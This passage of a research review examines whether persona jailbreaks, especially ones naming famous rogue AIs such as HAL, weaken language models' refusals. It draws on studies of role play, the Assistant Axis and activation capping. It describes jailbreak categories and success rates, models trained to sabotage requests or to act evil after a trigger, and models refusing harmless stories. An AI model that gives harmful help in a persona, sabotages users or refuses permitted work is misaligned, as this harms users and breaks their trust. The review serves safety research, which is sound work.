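Only the fall for GPT-4o was statistically significant. It came mostly from the score for behaving like the character, which dropped from 2.839 to 2.607, and partly from the score for talking like the character. The scores for knowing facts about the character fell too, but not significantly. So GPT-4o seems to have relied on the name more for how to act than for what had happened in the story. On the other benchmark, RoleAgentBench, GPT-4o mini compared pairs of replies, and for all three models it more often chose the reply written with the name shown.

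Peng and Chen then tried to make up for the missing names by giving the models each character's Myers-Briggs personality type, with an explanation of its four letters. On the 43 CharacterEval characters for which a public database listed a type, GPT-4o's score rose from 2.801 to between 2.875 and 2.975, depending on how the researchers had obtained the type. The score rose most when GPT-4o had produced the type itself by taking a personality test in character, without being given the character's name. The gain was about as large as the loss from hiding the name, or larger. Gemini gained little and Llama nothing. At least for GPT-4o, a short description could replace what the name had supplied, as the mixture formula would predict.

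The study shows that a model can pick up behaviour from a character's name even when it has a full profile, and that the effect is small and varies between models. It doesn't measure refusals, because the benchmarks contain ordinary conversations.

Two other studies from 2026 support the same conclusion. In *ACTOR* (Gao, Ju and colleagues, 2026), models read about a character from a novel and chose what the character did next from four options, three of them invented. Adding the book's title and the characters' names raised every model's accuracy. The gain was only 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points for three models that the researchers had trained on this kind of choice, and larger for the models without this training.

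*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found a much bigger effect. The researchers asked models about veiled insults in the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*, then asked again after renaming the characters in two different ways, keeping the dialogue and relationships the same. Averaged over the two renamings, the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max fell from 67.9% to 58.2%, and that of the much smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 36.2% to 32.5%. A version of the small model that Kang and colleagues had trained on expert readings of the drama scored 63.4% before the renaming and 64.1% after.

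The test by Kang and colleagues is the best evidence here that a current model can depend heavily on familiar names. Nearly ten points of Qwen3.8-Max's score seem to have come from recognising the characters, even though the model was given the scene. In both studies, training made names matter less, perhaps because the models learned to use the rest of the text. Safety training might likewise teach a model to respond to the request and ignore who is supposed to be speaking, but neither study tested that.

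Peng and Chen warn that even when a character's name is hidden, a model may still recognise the character from a nickname, a famous trait or the names of other people in the conversation. When they hid Harry Potter's name, for instance, they left Ron's and Hermione's in place. A jailbreak test that uses full descriptions would have the same problem, because a model trained on text about the film would still recognise an invented AI that runs a spaceship and turns on its crew as HAL. A description that could fit any AI would avoid this, but it may conflict with the model's prior knowledge of HAL. The known name would then introduce a contradiction that the invented name doesn't.

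Researchers could check whether the model recognises the renamed character by showing it the description, with the invented name, in a separate conversation and asking whether the character comes from a known story. They could then analyse the recognised and unrecognised descriptions separately. If a model recognises HAL under a false name and the jailbreak works just as well, its knowledge of his story may still be weakening its refusals.

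The renaming also has to be thorough. *The Geometry of Ignorance* replaced the longest names first, with "Hermione Granger" before "Hermione", so that no stray surnames were left behind. It also used several alternative names for each character. Kang and colleagues changed aliases as well as names.

### Named rogue AIs

Three searches of a preprint archive and one general web search, naming HAL 9000, Skynet, Ultron (the murderous robot in Marvel's *Avengers* stories) and GLaDOS (the hostile computer in the *Portal* video games), found no study that compares any of them with an invented AI given the same description. The searches didn't cover forums and news sites separately, so someone may have run an informal comparison. Until a proper study appears, nobody can say from direct evidence whether prompts using HAL get past refusals more often than prompts using an unknown AI with the same description.

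The closest study is Milička and Bednářová's *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026). Sydney was a persona that emerged by accident in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 and became notorious for the strange way it talked about its relationship with people. Microsoft soon changed the system so that users could no longer reach it, but newspapers, blogs and social media had already reproduced many of the conversations. Milička and Bednářová argue that these texts entered the training data of later models, which can therefore imitate Sydney.

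Milička and Bednářová had twelve models write children's stories about pairs of animals, many of them meant as hidden metaphors for relations between humans and AI. Each model wrote in three conditions: with no instructions about who it was, with only a short line telling it that it was Sydney, and with the full instructions that Microsoft originally gave the Bing chatbot. This produced 378 stories per model, or 4,536 in total.

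The name alone could bring back some of Sydney's manner. The original Sydney was known for repeating nearly identical short phrases, which the researchers attributed to a technical fault in how Bing generated text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no such fault, yet it wrote a passage in the same repetitive style when told only that it was Sydney. The researchers picked out this one example and did not measure the effect, but an invented name could hardly have produced the same style.

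Some models also refused to write these harmless stories, most often when given the full original instructions. In that condition, Claude 3 Opus refused 59 of the 126 stories and GPT-4o refused 25. The instructions are long and restrictive, and they forbid the chatbot to reveal its name. These rules probably caused the additional refusals, and the notorious name by itself was less of an obstacle. The models had particular trouble with stories that were supposed to be about the author's own situation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out that it was Claude and not Sydney, then wrote the story anyway.

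The study tests two of the four conditions in the two-by-two design, a known name with a thin description and the same name with a full one. It has no invented names, so we can't tell how many of the refusals came from Sydney's reputation. It also has no harmful requests. Both would be easy to add, because Milička and Bednářová published their code, and replacing Sydney's name throughout would give the same instructions to an invented chatbot.

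## Whether it matters that the character is an AI

Changing only a character's name doesn't show whether it matters that the character is an AI. No experiment described so far compares an AI character with a human character with the same permissions and orders, but three studies provide partial evidence.

### Arguments in both directions

Under the persona selection model, proposed by Anthropic researchers, a story about a machine that breaks its rules is about an AI like the Assistant, while a story about a bank robber isn't. The researchers therefore recommend adding good AI characters to the training data.

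In the mixture formula, the advantage of an AI character would appear in the starting odds, so the type of character could matter even when the descriptions match. A chat contains many signs that the speaker is a machine, often including a system prompt that identifies it as one. These signs fit an unrestricted AI as well as they fit the Assistant, but they count against a human criminal. As an invented example, suppose the odds of the character relative to the Assistant start at 1 to 99 for the AI and 1 to 999 for the criminal, and the same description multiplies both by 200. If either character helps with 80% of harmful requests and the Assistant helps with 2%, harmful compliance is 54% with the AI and 15% with the criminal.

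On the other hand, a character's similarity to the Assistant may depend little on whether the character is an AI. The Assistant is polite, knowledgeable and eager to help, so a human consultant may resemble it more than Skynet does. Developers also have more reason to train against AI characters, because so many jailbreaks use them. In the mixture formula, that training would lower the starting odds of the unrestricted AI but might not change the criminal's.

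A character's resemblance to the Assistant could even work against the attacker. The model may adopt such a character easily but keep the Assistant's habit of refusing.

### Simulated AIs and other role play

Yu and colleagues sorted their 448 jailbreak prompts from 2023 into five categories. Prompts in the largest category ask the model to simulate an AI with different powers or rules. Role-play prompts give it a persona or an imagined scene. As before, any reply that isn't a refusal counts as a success, and the harm score runs from 0 to 3.

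| Category | Prompts | Average words | Success rate | Mean worst-case harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised purpose | 10 | 40 | 21% | 0.71 |
| Required form of reply | 42 | 117 | 20% | 0.70 |
| Role play | 141 | 253 | 24% | 0.83 |
| Combined strategies | 37 | 318 | 29% | 0.95 |
| Simulated AI | 218 | 359 | 27% | 0.91 |

The simulated AIs did slightly better than the other role play, by three percentage points in success and 0.08 in harm. They led on all six kinds of harmful request, by two to four points in success. That consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same prompts produced all six results, so any other difference between the two groups of prompts would also tend to appear in all six.

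The gaps are tiny compared with the variation within each category. The standard deviation of the success rate was 0.41 for simulated AIs and 0.39 for role play, so the gap is about a thirteenth of a standard deviation. For harm, the standard deviations were 1.32 and 1.28, and the gap is about a sixteenth. Knowing that a prompt simulates an AI therefore barely helps predict whether it will work.

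If each prompt counts as one observation, with this much variation, the standard error of the gap is about 4.3 points, which is larger than the gap itself. The true error is probably smaller, because some of the variation comes from the requests rather than the prompts.

Even a precise estimate wouldn't settle the matter, because the two groups also differed in length. The prompts that simulated an AI were about 129 tokens longer on average, or 0.41 standard deviations. If the 0.21 correlation between length and success on ChatGPT holds for all three models that Yu and colleagues tested, the difference in length alone predicts a gap of roughly

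0.41 × 0.21 × 0.40 = 0.034,

or 3.4 points, which is the whole observed gap. This doesn't prove that length was responsible, since longer prompts may simply contain more orders, and orders may be what works. But the comparison gives no reason to credit the AI character with the difference.

The categories also don't correspond neatly to AI and human characters. Of the three patterns in the simulated-AI category, only one asks the model to play a different AI. The other two ask it to pretend to be itself with greater privileges or with its behaviour reversed. The role-play category includes imagined worlds as well as characters, so some of its prompts may not depend on a persona.

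### Mapping 275 characters inside a model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured directly how much different characters resemble the Assistant inside a model. They studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, in five steps:

1. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 human and non-human roles, from gamer to oracle. They wrote five system prompts for each role, and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently.
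2. Each model answered every question under every system prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. It also answered the questions as itself, with a neutral system prompt or none.
3. Another language model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all.
4. For each role, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity in a middle layer over the answers that played it. This gave one list of numbers, or vector, for the role. A role the model sometimes played fully and sometimes partly could have two vectors.
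5. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on.

The first direction was nearly the same in all three models. It ran from professional roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant to characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans. The ordinary Assistant was only 3% of the way in from the professional end, but it was much nearer the middle on the next nine directions. Characters inside these models therefore differ mainly in how similar they are to the Assistant.

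Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis by a simple subtraction:

axis = average activity as the Assistant − average activity across fully played roles.

A character's position on this axis measures how closely it resembles the Assistant, not how human it is, since the far end includes hermits, pilgrims and actors as well as ghosts and whales. The robot was not among the most extreme roles at either end of the first direction. It stood out only on the third, which differed more between models and which the researchers interpreted tentatively. On that direction, the robot appeared in Qwen with the hacker, spy, saboteur and smuggler, opposite the caregiver and counselor. In Llama, it appeared with the mathematician and the virus. These models seem to associate a robot more with coldness than with the Assistant.

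The method may suit AI characters poorly, though. The judge's instructions gave "not mentioning being an AI" as an example of full role play, along with the model giving itself another name. This works for a pirate, but a model playing a robot may correctly say that it is a machine. Because the axis uses only fully played roles, it could partly measure whether the speaker claims to be an AI. A rogue AI might then appear close to the Assistant only because it says it is an AI.

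Lu and colleagues also took the axis from post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to push the versions that had only been pretrained towards the Assistant. Given openings such as "My job is to" to continue, these models then described supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, more often and mentioned religious purposes less. The researchers concluded that the Assistant comes mainly from helpful human characters in pretraining and acquires associations such as being an AI later. If so, stories about machines are not obviously more relevant to the Assistant than stories about helpful people.

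The models also took on different identities when the researchers pushed them away from the Assistant. The researchers gave each model professional roles, such as lawyer and debugger, which it would normally play while still calling itself an AI. When pushed, Gemma usually took on a non-human identity with a software-like name, while Qwen often invented a human life, including a birthplace. Llama was evenly split between human and non-human identities. If models are especially inclined to adopt AI characters, the strength of that tendency probably varies between models.

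### The axis and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a character's position on the axis affects harmful compliance. They used 1,100 pairs of a persona prompt and a harmful question from Shah and colleagues' 2023 dataset. The three models gave harmful responses between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time with the personas, compared with between 0.5% and 4.5% with the questions alone.

The example personas are all human, including an eco-extremist, an embittered tutor and a conspiracy theorist. So an attacker doesn't need an AI character to get past these models' refusals. The size of the effect is less certain, because some of the questions ask the character about its own methods or opinions. Without the persona, these questions make less sense and give the Assistant less to answer, so the rate for the questions alone may be artificially low.

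When the researchers pushed the models towards the Assistant end of the axis, harmful responses fell substantially. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. Usually the models still engaged with the question but gave harmless advice. Pushing them the other way slightly raised the rate of harmful responses.

A gentler method, activation capping, changes the model's activity only when it moves too far from the Assistant:

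h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the activity at one layer, v is the axis and ⟨h, v⟩ is the activity's position along the axis. The formula raises any position below the floor τ to τ and leaves the rest unchanged. With the floor set at about the Assistant's usual position, capping several layers at once cut harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. In one conversation, the capped Qwen still agreed to play an information broker who deals in insider trading, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested ethical alternatives.

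The most relevant test for AI characters used all 275 roles. Lu and colleagues had the model play each role and answer one of ten unrelated questions, then asked it one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first answer was from the Assistant along the axis, the more often the second was harmful. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in how often the second answer was harmful.

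The character's morals matter too. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon produced more harmful answers. Similarly, in a model that Su and colleagues fine-tuned to show an evil character only after a trigger, successful jailbreaks raised activity along the "evil" direction only when the trigger was present. A persona jailbreak seems to need both a move away from the Assistant and a character willing to do harm, and a human character can meet both conditions. Making the character an AI would help only if it made the move easier or the character more willing.

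Lu and colleagues report one correlation per model across all the roles, without separating machine roles from human ones. Their three models are also open and have no reasoning training, and they note that none is at the frontier. Leading commercial models may be much less likely to leave the Assistant persona.

### Learning from stories about people

Lu and colleagues measured resemblance from a model's internal activity. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers inferred it from behaviour. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 on thousands of short third-person stories about people, then looked for the characters' habits in the Assistant's ordinary conversations.

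The central experiments compared two types of character. In half the stories, a helpful character started talking about bees whenever it was told not to do something. In the other half, a dismissive character responded to the same cue by talking about crows. After the fine-tuning, the researchers gave the Assistant the cue and counted how often it mentioned each animal. They also trained models with the animals swapped, in case one habit was easier to learn. They chose odd habits so that any that appeared in the Assistant must have come from the stories.

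| Rival characters | Model | Habit of the first character | Habit of the second character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and dismissive | Kimi-K2.6 | about 50% | about 10% |
| Giving help and seeking help | Kimi-K2.6 | about 30% | about 20% |
| From an elite and a non-elite university | GPT-4.1 | 49.6% | 21.7% |

The Assistant took on habits from both characters in each pair, but more often from the one more like itself, which the researchers call the affinity effect. For the first two pairs, they wrote one character to be polite and helpful, like the Assistant, and the other to be different, but didn't measure the resemblance. The characters may therefore also have differed in unintended ways. The university test was much better controlled, because the two groups' stories came from the same template and only the university's name changed.

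The university result requires reasoning in the opposite direction. Nothing obvious makes the Assistant resemble a Yale graduate, so the researchers inferred a resemblance from its preference for the elite characters' habits. This works only if resemblance is what makes habits transfer, which another experiment supports. The researchers paired an ordinary helpful character with one who was sarcastic, used lists and ended each reply in French, then used system prompts to give the model these features one by one. As they added features, the model tended to use the sarcastic character's habit more and the ordinary helper's less.

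The same thing happened with whole personas. When a system prompt made the fine-tuned model dismissive, it used the dismissive character's habit more than the helpful one's. This suggests that a jailbreak prompt evoking a rogue AI could bring out behaviour the model learned from any similar character, including ruthless humans. An invented rogue AI could have this effect as well as a famous one.

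The researchers also tried stories about AIs. The Assistant didn't adopt significantly more from these than from the stories about people, so they suggest that being an AI matters less than how a character behaves. This is the most direct evidence on whether AI characters have more influence than human ones, but it is weak. The researchers describe these experiments as preliminary and give no figures, and a difference that isn't statistically significant in a small test could still be large enough to matter.

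The result does help in interpreting the experiment by Tice and colleagues, who added stories about well-behaved AIs to the pretraining text but had no matching set about well-behaved people. Stories about well-behaved people might have improved the models' choices too. Grosse and colleagues found that a story about a man dying in a desert influenced an assistant's reply about shutdown, which also suggests that models don't treat stories about people and stories about AIs separately.

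When 100 of the 6,000 training stories in *Story Imprinting* showed a helper giving subtly dangerous advice after an insult, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and none with a polite one. Without those stories, the rate with rude users was under 1%. But the model was sabotaging harmless requests, not failing to refuse harmful ones, since the users wanted ordinary advice about things like cooking and home repairs.

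### What bears on refusals

Only Yu and colleagues compared AI characters with other role play and also counted refusals. The small difference they found could easily come from prompt length. Lu and colleagues' jailbreak tests measured harmful answers and show that moving a model away from the Assistant makes them more likely, but the tests didn't compare AI with human personas. Their map of the 275 roles and the affinity effect show which characters are close to the Assistant and which ones it learns from, but neither establishes whether a model playing a character close to the Assistant will refuse more or less often.

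Researchers could use the tools that Lu and colleagues built to test whether being an AI matters beyond a character's resemblance to the Assistant. They could write pairs of prompts that give an AI and a human the same history, permissions and orders, measure how far each character is from the Assistant on the axis, and send both the same harmful requests. If being an AI matters only through resemblance, AI and human characters that are equally wicked and equally far from the Assistant should get past refusals about equally often. If the AI characters succeeded more often, being an AI would have an effect that the axis doesn't capture. If they succeeded less often, extra training against rule-breaking AIs would be a plausible reason.

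## Whether a safety-trained model will act out a villain it knows

A model can know a character well and still not act like it. A model trained on many summaries of *2001* can describe how HAL 9000 kills his crew and can probably imitate his calm voice, but it might still refuse a harmful request from a user who addresses it as HAL. Prior knowledge of a character can weaken refusals only if the model also acts on that knowledge. Otherwise, the name changes the manner of the reply but not the refusal. If the model doesn't know the character, the name adds only what it happens to suggest.

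In the mixture formula, a model's knowledge of a character raises that character's weight, and willingness is the chance that the character helps once it is speaking. The worked examples assumed this chance was high. Researchers who study role play for fiction and games suspect that safety training makes models bad at playing villains, so they have measured something close to willingness.

### Grading characters from good to villainous

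In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort characters from a large collection of book scenes into four moral levels. Moral paragons are virtuous and selfless, like Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*. Flawed-but-good characters mean well but have faults or use questionable methods. Egoists put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm. Villains set out to hurt people or cause chaos, like Joffrey Baratheon in *Game of Thrones*. Only 2.6% of the characters were villains, so the researchers built a balanced test set with 200 characters at each level.

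They told each model that it was an expert actor, gave it the character's profile and the scene, and had it continue the story. Another language model then listed every way in which the performance contradicted the profile and gave each error a severity from 1 to 5. The fidelity score was

S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × Dₘ + 0.15 × T,

where D is the sum of the severities, Dₘ is the worst single error and T is the number of turns the character spoke. A character who spoke ten times and made one error of severity 4 would score 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 1.5 = 4.1. The last term is there because a character who speaks more has more chances to make mistakes.

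The leaderboard covers eighteen model versions that were current in 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, Grok 4, Qwen3-Max and several DeepSeek models. The table gives the average over all the models.

| Moral level | Average fidelity |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the decline came between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists. Scores fell only another 0.09 points from egoists to villains, so the difficulty starts with selfishness rather than outright malice. The pattern was the same whether the prompt told the model that it was the character or that it was playing the character. Reasoning before answering didn't help. Seven models could answer with or without reasoning, and their average score for villains was 2.59 without it and 2.57 with it.

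Yi and colleagues also found that villains lost the most points when they were hypocritical, deceitful or selfish. They attribute this to safety training, which teaches a model to be honest and helpful. Some of their figures fit that explanation badly. Loyal characters lost more points than cruel ones, even among the paragons, though developers don't train chatbots to avoid loyalty.

In one of their examples, a scene between two scheming fantasy rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 turned a battle of wits into a shouting match with insults, threats and shoving. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept the calculated smiles and veiled provocations. Claude was more menacing than the characters called for, but it failed at the patient manipulation that made them dangerous.

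General ability did not predict how well a model played villains. The researchers compared their results with the Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. GLM-4.6 was the best villain but ranked tenth in the Arena, while Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning tied for first in the Arena and ranked fourteenth as a villain. The correlation between the two published scores works out at about 0.04 across all eighteen entries.

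Yi and colleagues conclude that models with strong safety training struggle most to play villains, and they point to the Claude models. But they didn't measure how strong each model's safety training was, and the two models that played villains worst were Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3, not Claude models. They also didn't compare the models with human writers, so they can't rule out that villains are simply harder to write. To show that safety training is responsible, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after it.

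### Known villains, invented villains and preference training

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, made that comparison and also tested whether a character's fame matters. They wrote profiles for 109 characters from well-known films, dramas and animations and 102 characters invented for the study, using the same template for all of them. The profiles averaged 550 to 620 words. GPT-4o rated each character's morals from the profile, classing 106 as moral and 105 as immoral. Five open models then played the characters in single-question interviews and in longer scenes with two other characters.

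| Test | Advantage of known over invented characters | Advantage of moral over immoral characters |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews (scores around 4.5) | −0.01 to 0.07 | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| Scenes (scores around 20 to 40) | −4.5 to −1.7 | 5.9 to 9.2 |

The ranges cover the five models. Fame made almost no difference in the interviews. In the scenes, the models did slightly better with invented characters, though the gap was statistically significant for only one model. Every model did worse with immoral characters in both tests.

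Jun and colleagues point out that all their profiles were detailed, so the result doesn't show that fame is irrelevant when a prompt describes the character only briefly. By the mixture argument, prior knowledge should matter least when the description is full. Effects were also small in the anonymised role-play benchmarks, which used full profiles.

To test whether morals caused the gap, the researchers rewrote some moral characters as immoral ones while keeping their personal details. Scores in the scenes fell by about 20 points. Turning immoral characters into moral ones raised scores by only 2 to 3.5 points.

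The before-and-after test used two versions of OLMo 3.1, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. One version had been trained to follow instructions. The other had also gone through preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Preference training raised fidelity to the profile slightly for moral characters, from 15.9 to 16.7, and cut it for immoral characters from 13.4 to 7.0. It is unlikely to have erased what the model knew about immoral characters, especially as the model was given the profile. It reduced the model's tendency or ability to use that information. This is the best evidence here that post-training can make a model less likely to act out a character without removing its knowledge of that character, although the evidence comes from one family of models and a judge that scored fiction.

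### Removing the character from a single decision

A fidelity score describes a whole performance, so it can't show whether a character made a particular choice because of its profile or because the model would have made that choice anyway. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations one decision at a time.

The researchers collected twenty English short stories and twenty Chinese drama scripts and cut each one off between about 50% and 70% of the way through. A language model turned the text up to that point into a description of the setting and a profile for each main character. Six recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, then each played out all forty stories. Nobody directed the plot, so the characters acted on their own motives.

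A judge model picked out the choices with consequences, 3,846 in all, and placed each action on a five-step scale:

- yield, which means giving way
- hold, which means waiting or avoiding action
- press, which means pursuing a goal by ordinary means
- oppose, which means openly challenging someone
- cross, which means using force, threats, theft or deception, or breaking a rule

For every choice, Zhang and colleagues compared what the profile called for, what the character did, and what the same model did without the profile. For the last of these, they replaced the profile with one sentence saying that the model was a character in the story, but kept the character's name, location and memories and the events so far. They also interviewed the characters during the stories and excluded those who had stopped matching their profiles, which left 2,824 choices.

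The characters acted within their profiles 80% to 86% of the time, but in about three choices in four, the action the model took without the profile was already one the profile allowed. The profile demonstrably changed the step on the scale in only 7% to 18% of choices, so much of what looks like good acting was what the model would have done without the profile.

The model's default was more cautious than the profile called for in about one choice in six and less cautious in one in ten.

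| Step the profile called for | Taken without the profile | Taken with the profile | Weaker action taken with the profile | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 59% | 67% | 0% | 4.5% |
| Hold | 66% | 69% | 3% | 6.8% |
| Press | 80% | 86% | 3% | 52.9% |
| Oppose | 70% | 85% | 8% | 18.3% |
| Cross | 66% | 80% | 20% | 17.5% |

Characters whose profiles called for crossing a line did so 80% of the time, so these models didn't refuse to write bad behaviour. GPT-5.5 was the most reluctant, at 64%. But the models fell short of the profile far more often at this step than at any other. Crossing a line here includes lying and hiding facts, which ordinary people also do, so the 80% doesn't measure how often the characters acted as villains.

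A model can describe a character's traits accurately without acting on them. The profile of one character, Isolde Varne, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. The model playing her affirmed this in every interview and got full marks. But when the profile called for a forceful act, the model made a more cautious choice, and it made the same choice with the profile removed. Across all the characters, those who described their traits more accurately were no more likely to have their choices changed by their profiles, with correlations between −0.22 and 0.09 depending on the model.

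The model could still infer a good deal about the character after the profile was removed at one decision, because the events leading up to that decision came from a story in which the profile was active. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the 7% to 18% as a lower limit. The human annotators also found the judging difficult. They agreed only moderately on which step a profile called for, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

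The researchers chose stories that none of the six models recognised, so the models knew each character only from the full description they were given. The study is therefore evidence only about the models' willingness to play a villain. They might have played a villain they had read about more boldly or more timidly.

Zhang and colleagues describe a choice as the product of two influences:

chance of an action ∝ (how strongly the character calls for it) × (how willing the model is to produce it).

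In the mixture formula, a character who takes over brings its own behaviour with it, but here the model's reluctance applies to whatever the character does. As an invented example, suppose a rogue AI's description favours a threatening tone over a polite one, and harmful help over refusal, by 9 to 1 in both cases. If the model is equally willing to write either tone, the reply is threatening 90% of the time. If the model's own odds of giving harmful help are 1 to 99, the combined odds are 9 to 99, and it helps about 8% of the time.

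A more forceful description could still overcome this reluctance. If the character favored harmful help by 99 to 1, the combined odds would be even. Only a model with no willingness to give such help would be safe from every character.

### What remains of the Assistant inside a role

Evidence from models' internal activity suggests why the Assistant's caution might carry over into a role. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare the Assistant with other speakers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, such as the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, with only a few active at any moment.

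The researchers studied Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, in three settings. The model replied as the Assistant, replied as one of four personas (a shop janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy), or wrote a story about a character. In the first two settings, they gave it messages from users expressing emotions such as anger or joy.

A small group of features produced the Assistant's typical habits, such as offering help, comforting the user and asking if they had more questions. On average, these features were active in 82% of the Assistant's samples, 57% of the persona samples and at most about 2% of the story samples. One feature that made the model validate the user's feelings was active at least 99.5% of the time for the Assistant and all four personas, including the dog.

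Danilov and colleagues conclude that a persona is built on top of the Assistant, whereas a character in a story mostly lacks the Assistant's features. When they repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B, the features for the Assistant's habits and identity were active in 74% of the Assistant samples, 56% of the persona samples and almost none of the story samples.

The two kinds of prompt differed in more than the speaker, though. The Assistant and the personas answered upset or delighted users, while the story prompts only asked for a story. Some of the features may have responded to a user who needed comforting, which the story prompts lacked.

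The researchers also found features for what they call "immersive simulation mode". These were active in stories and role play but rarely in ordinary replies, and the researchers think they are related to drift along the Assistant Axis. When they suppressed these features, the model described a character from outside instead of speaking as the character. In a small test, twelve emotional conversations with Llama gradually raised the features' activity to the level seen in role play. Llama still repeated safety refusals in three of the conversations, so a model can be immersed by this measure and still refuse.

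If the same holds for hostile characters, a user who asks a chatbot to speak as HAL gets something closer to the Assistant playing HAL than to HAL himself. An AI character might even keep more of the Assistant than a human one would, because the factory robot had the strongest Assistant features of the four personas. But one harmless robot is weak evidence about rogue AIs. Danilov and colleagues found that the Assistant's friendliness persisted in a role, but they did not label any feature for refusing, and its refusals may not persist.

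The story result could mean that a villain in a narrated tale is less restrained than one who answers the user directly, but the study didn't test this. When Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a dangerous document with no Assistant present, the model changed the subject, so this model's caution, at least, doesn't depend entirely on who is speaking.

### Sounding like a villain and giving harmful help

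A model can adopt a villain's manner without giving the villain's help, or the reverse. Suppose a researcher invents a ship's computer called MERIDIAN that despises its crew. The researcher declares a recipe for leek soup to be forbidden information, then asks MERIDIAN for it. The model could reply in four ways.

| Reply | Sounds like a villain | Gives the forbidden help |
|---|---|---|
| MERIDIAN sneers that the crew are too stupid to eat soup and threatens to seal the galley | Yes | No |
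| MERIDIAN sneers at the crew, then lists the ingredients and steps | Yes | Yes |
| A polite reply lists the ingredients and steps and never mentions the ship | No | Yes |
| A polite reply declines | No | No |

A test that counts refusals might record the first reply as a successful jailbreak because the model never declined. A test of role play would also score it highly, but the reply tells the user nothing about soup. The third reply would fail as role play, but the user could cook from it. Yu and colleagues counted anything short of a refusal as a success, so theatrical replies like MERIDIAN's threat could have raised their success rate. A jailbreak study needs separate scores for style and for harmful compliance.

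Imitating a villain's speech does harm when the words themselves are harmful, as when a model insults an ethnic group in a dictator's voice. The offensive remarks that Deshpande and colleagues got from ChatGPT were harmful in this way.

Jun and colleagues measured both things at once while trying to make models better villains. Their method runs the model twice for each word it writes, once with the full profile and once with the immoral parts of the profile removed. It then adjusts the choice of word:

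adjusted score = score with full profile + α × (score with full profile − score with cleaned profile).

Setting α to 1 doubles the effect of the immoral parts. Llama Guard, a model that flags unsafe text, rated the safety of each line. The table shows the results for immoral characters.

| Model | Fidelity before | Fidelity after | Unsafe lines before | Unsafe lines after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4 | 14.4 | 0.30% | 0.69% |
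| Mistral Small | 15.8 | 24.4 | 0.22% | 0.50% |

The models became much more faithful to their villains, and fewer than one line in a hundred was unsafe. But the share of unsafe lines more than doubled, so faithfulness and safety aren't fully independent.

An older training experiment showed a clearer link between better role play and weaker safety. In *The Rise of Darkness* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on role-play dialogue and raised the share of villain dialogue in steps from none to half. Role-play scores rose and safety scores fell. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, which a jailbreak prompt can't do. The result agrees with Su and colleagues' finding that models fine-tuned to have an evil character answered most harmful requests.

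A serious objection to using any of the role-play studies as evidence about refusals is that they contain few requests for dangerous information, and most contain none. A villain in a novel threatens, lies and schemes, but rarely explains how to make a weapon, because the plot doesn't need the details. Jun and colleagues' scenes have low rates of unsafe lines, as one would expect when no other character asks for anything dangerous. A model could do badly on every test of playing a villain and still answer a harmful question.

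Some models seem to give harmful help in a villain persona even if they can't play the villain well. Lu and colleagues' three open models gave harmful responses to most persona jailbreaks, though models of the same general kind play villains poorly in fiction. Chowdhury and colleagues found that role play weakened the harm signal at the start of the reply, which could happen even if the performance was unconvincing. Harmful help also depends on being clear, patient and informative, which are the Assistant's strengths. Danilov and colleagues found that eagerness to help was among the features that persisted in their personas. A persona that lost the refusals but kept this eagerness would be more useful to an attacker than a convincing portrayal of HAL.

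The matched comparison of names can answer this objection if researchers score each reply for fidelity to the character, refusal and harmful compliance. If HAL's name makes replies more like HAL but leaves harmful compliance unchanged, the model has used its knowledge of the character without becoming less safe. If harmful compliance rises even when the replies don't sound like HAL, the name affects refusals in some way other than by improving the role-play.
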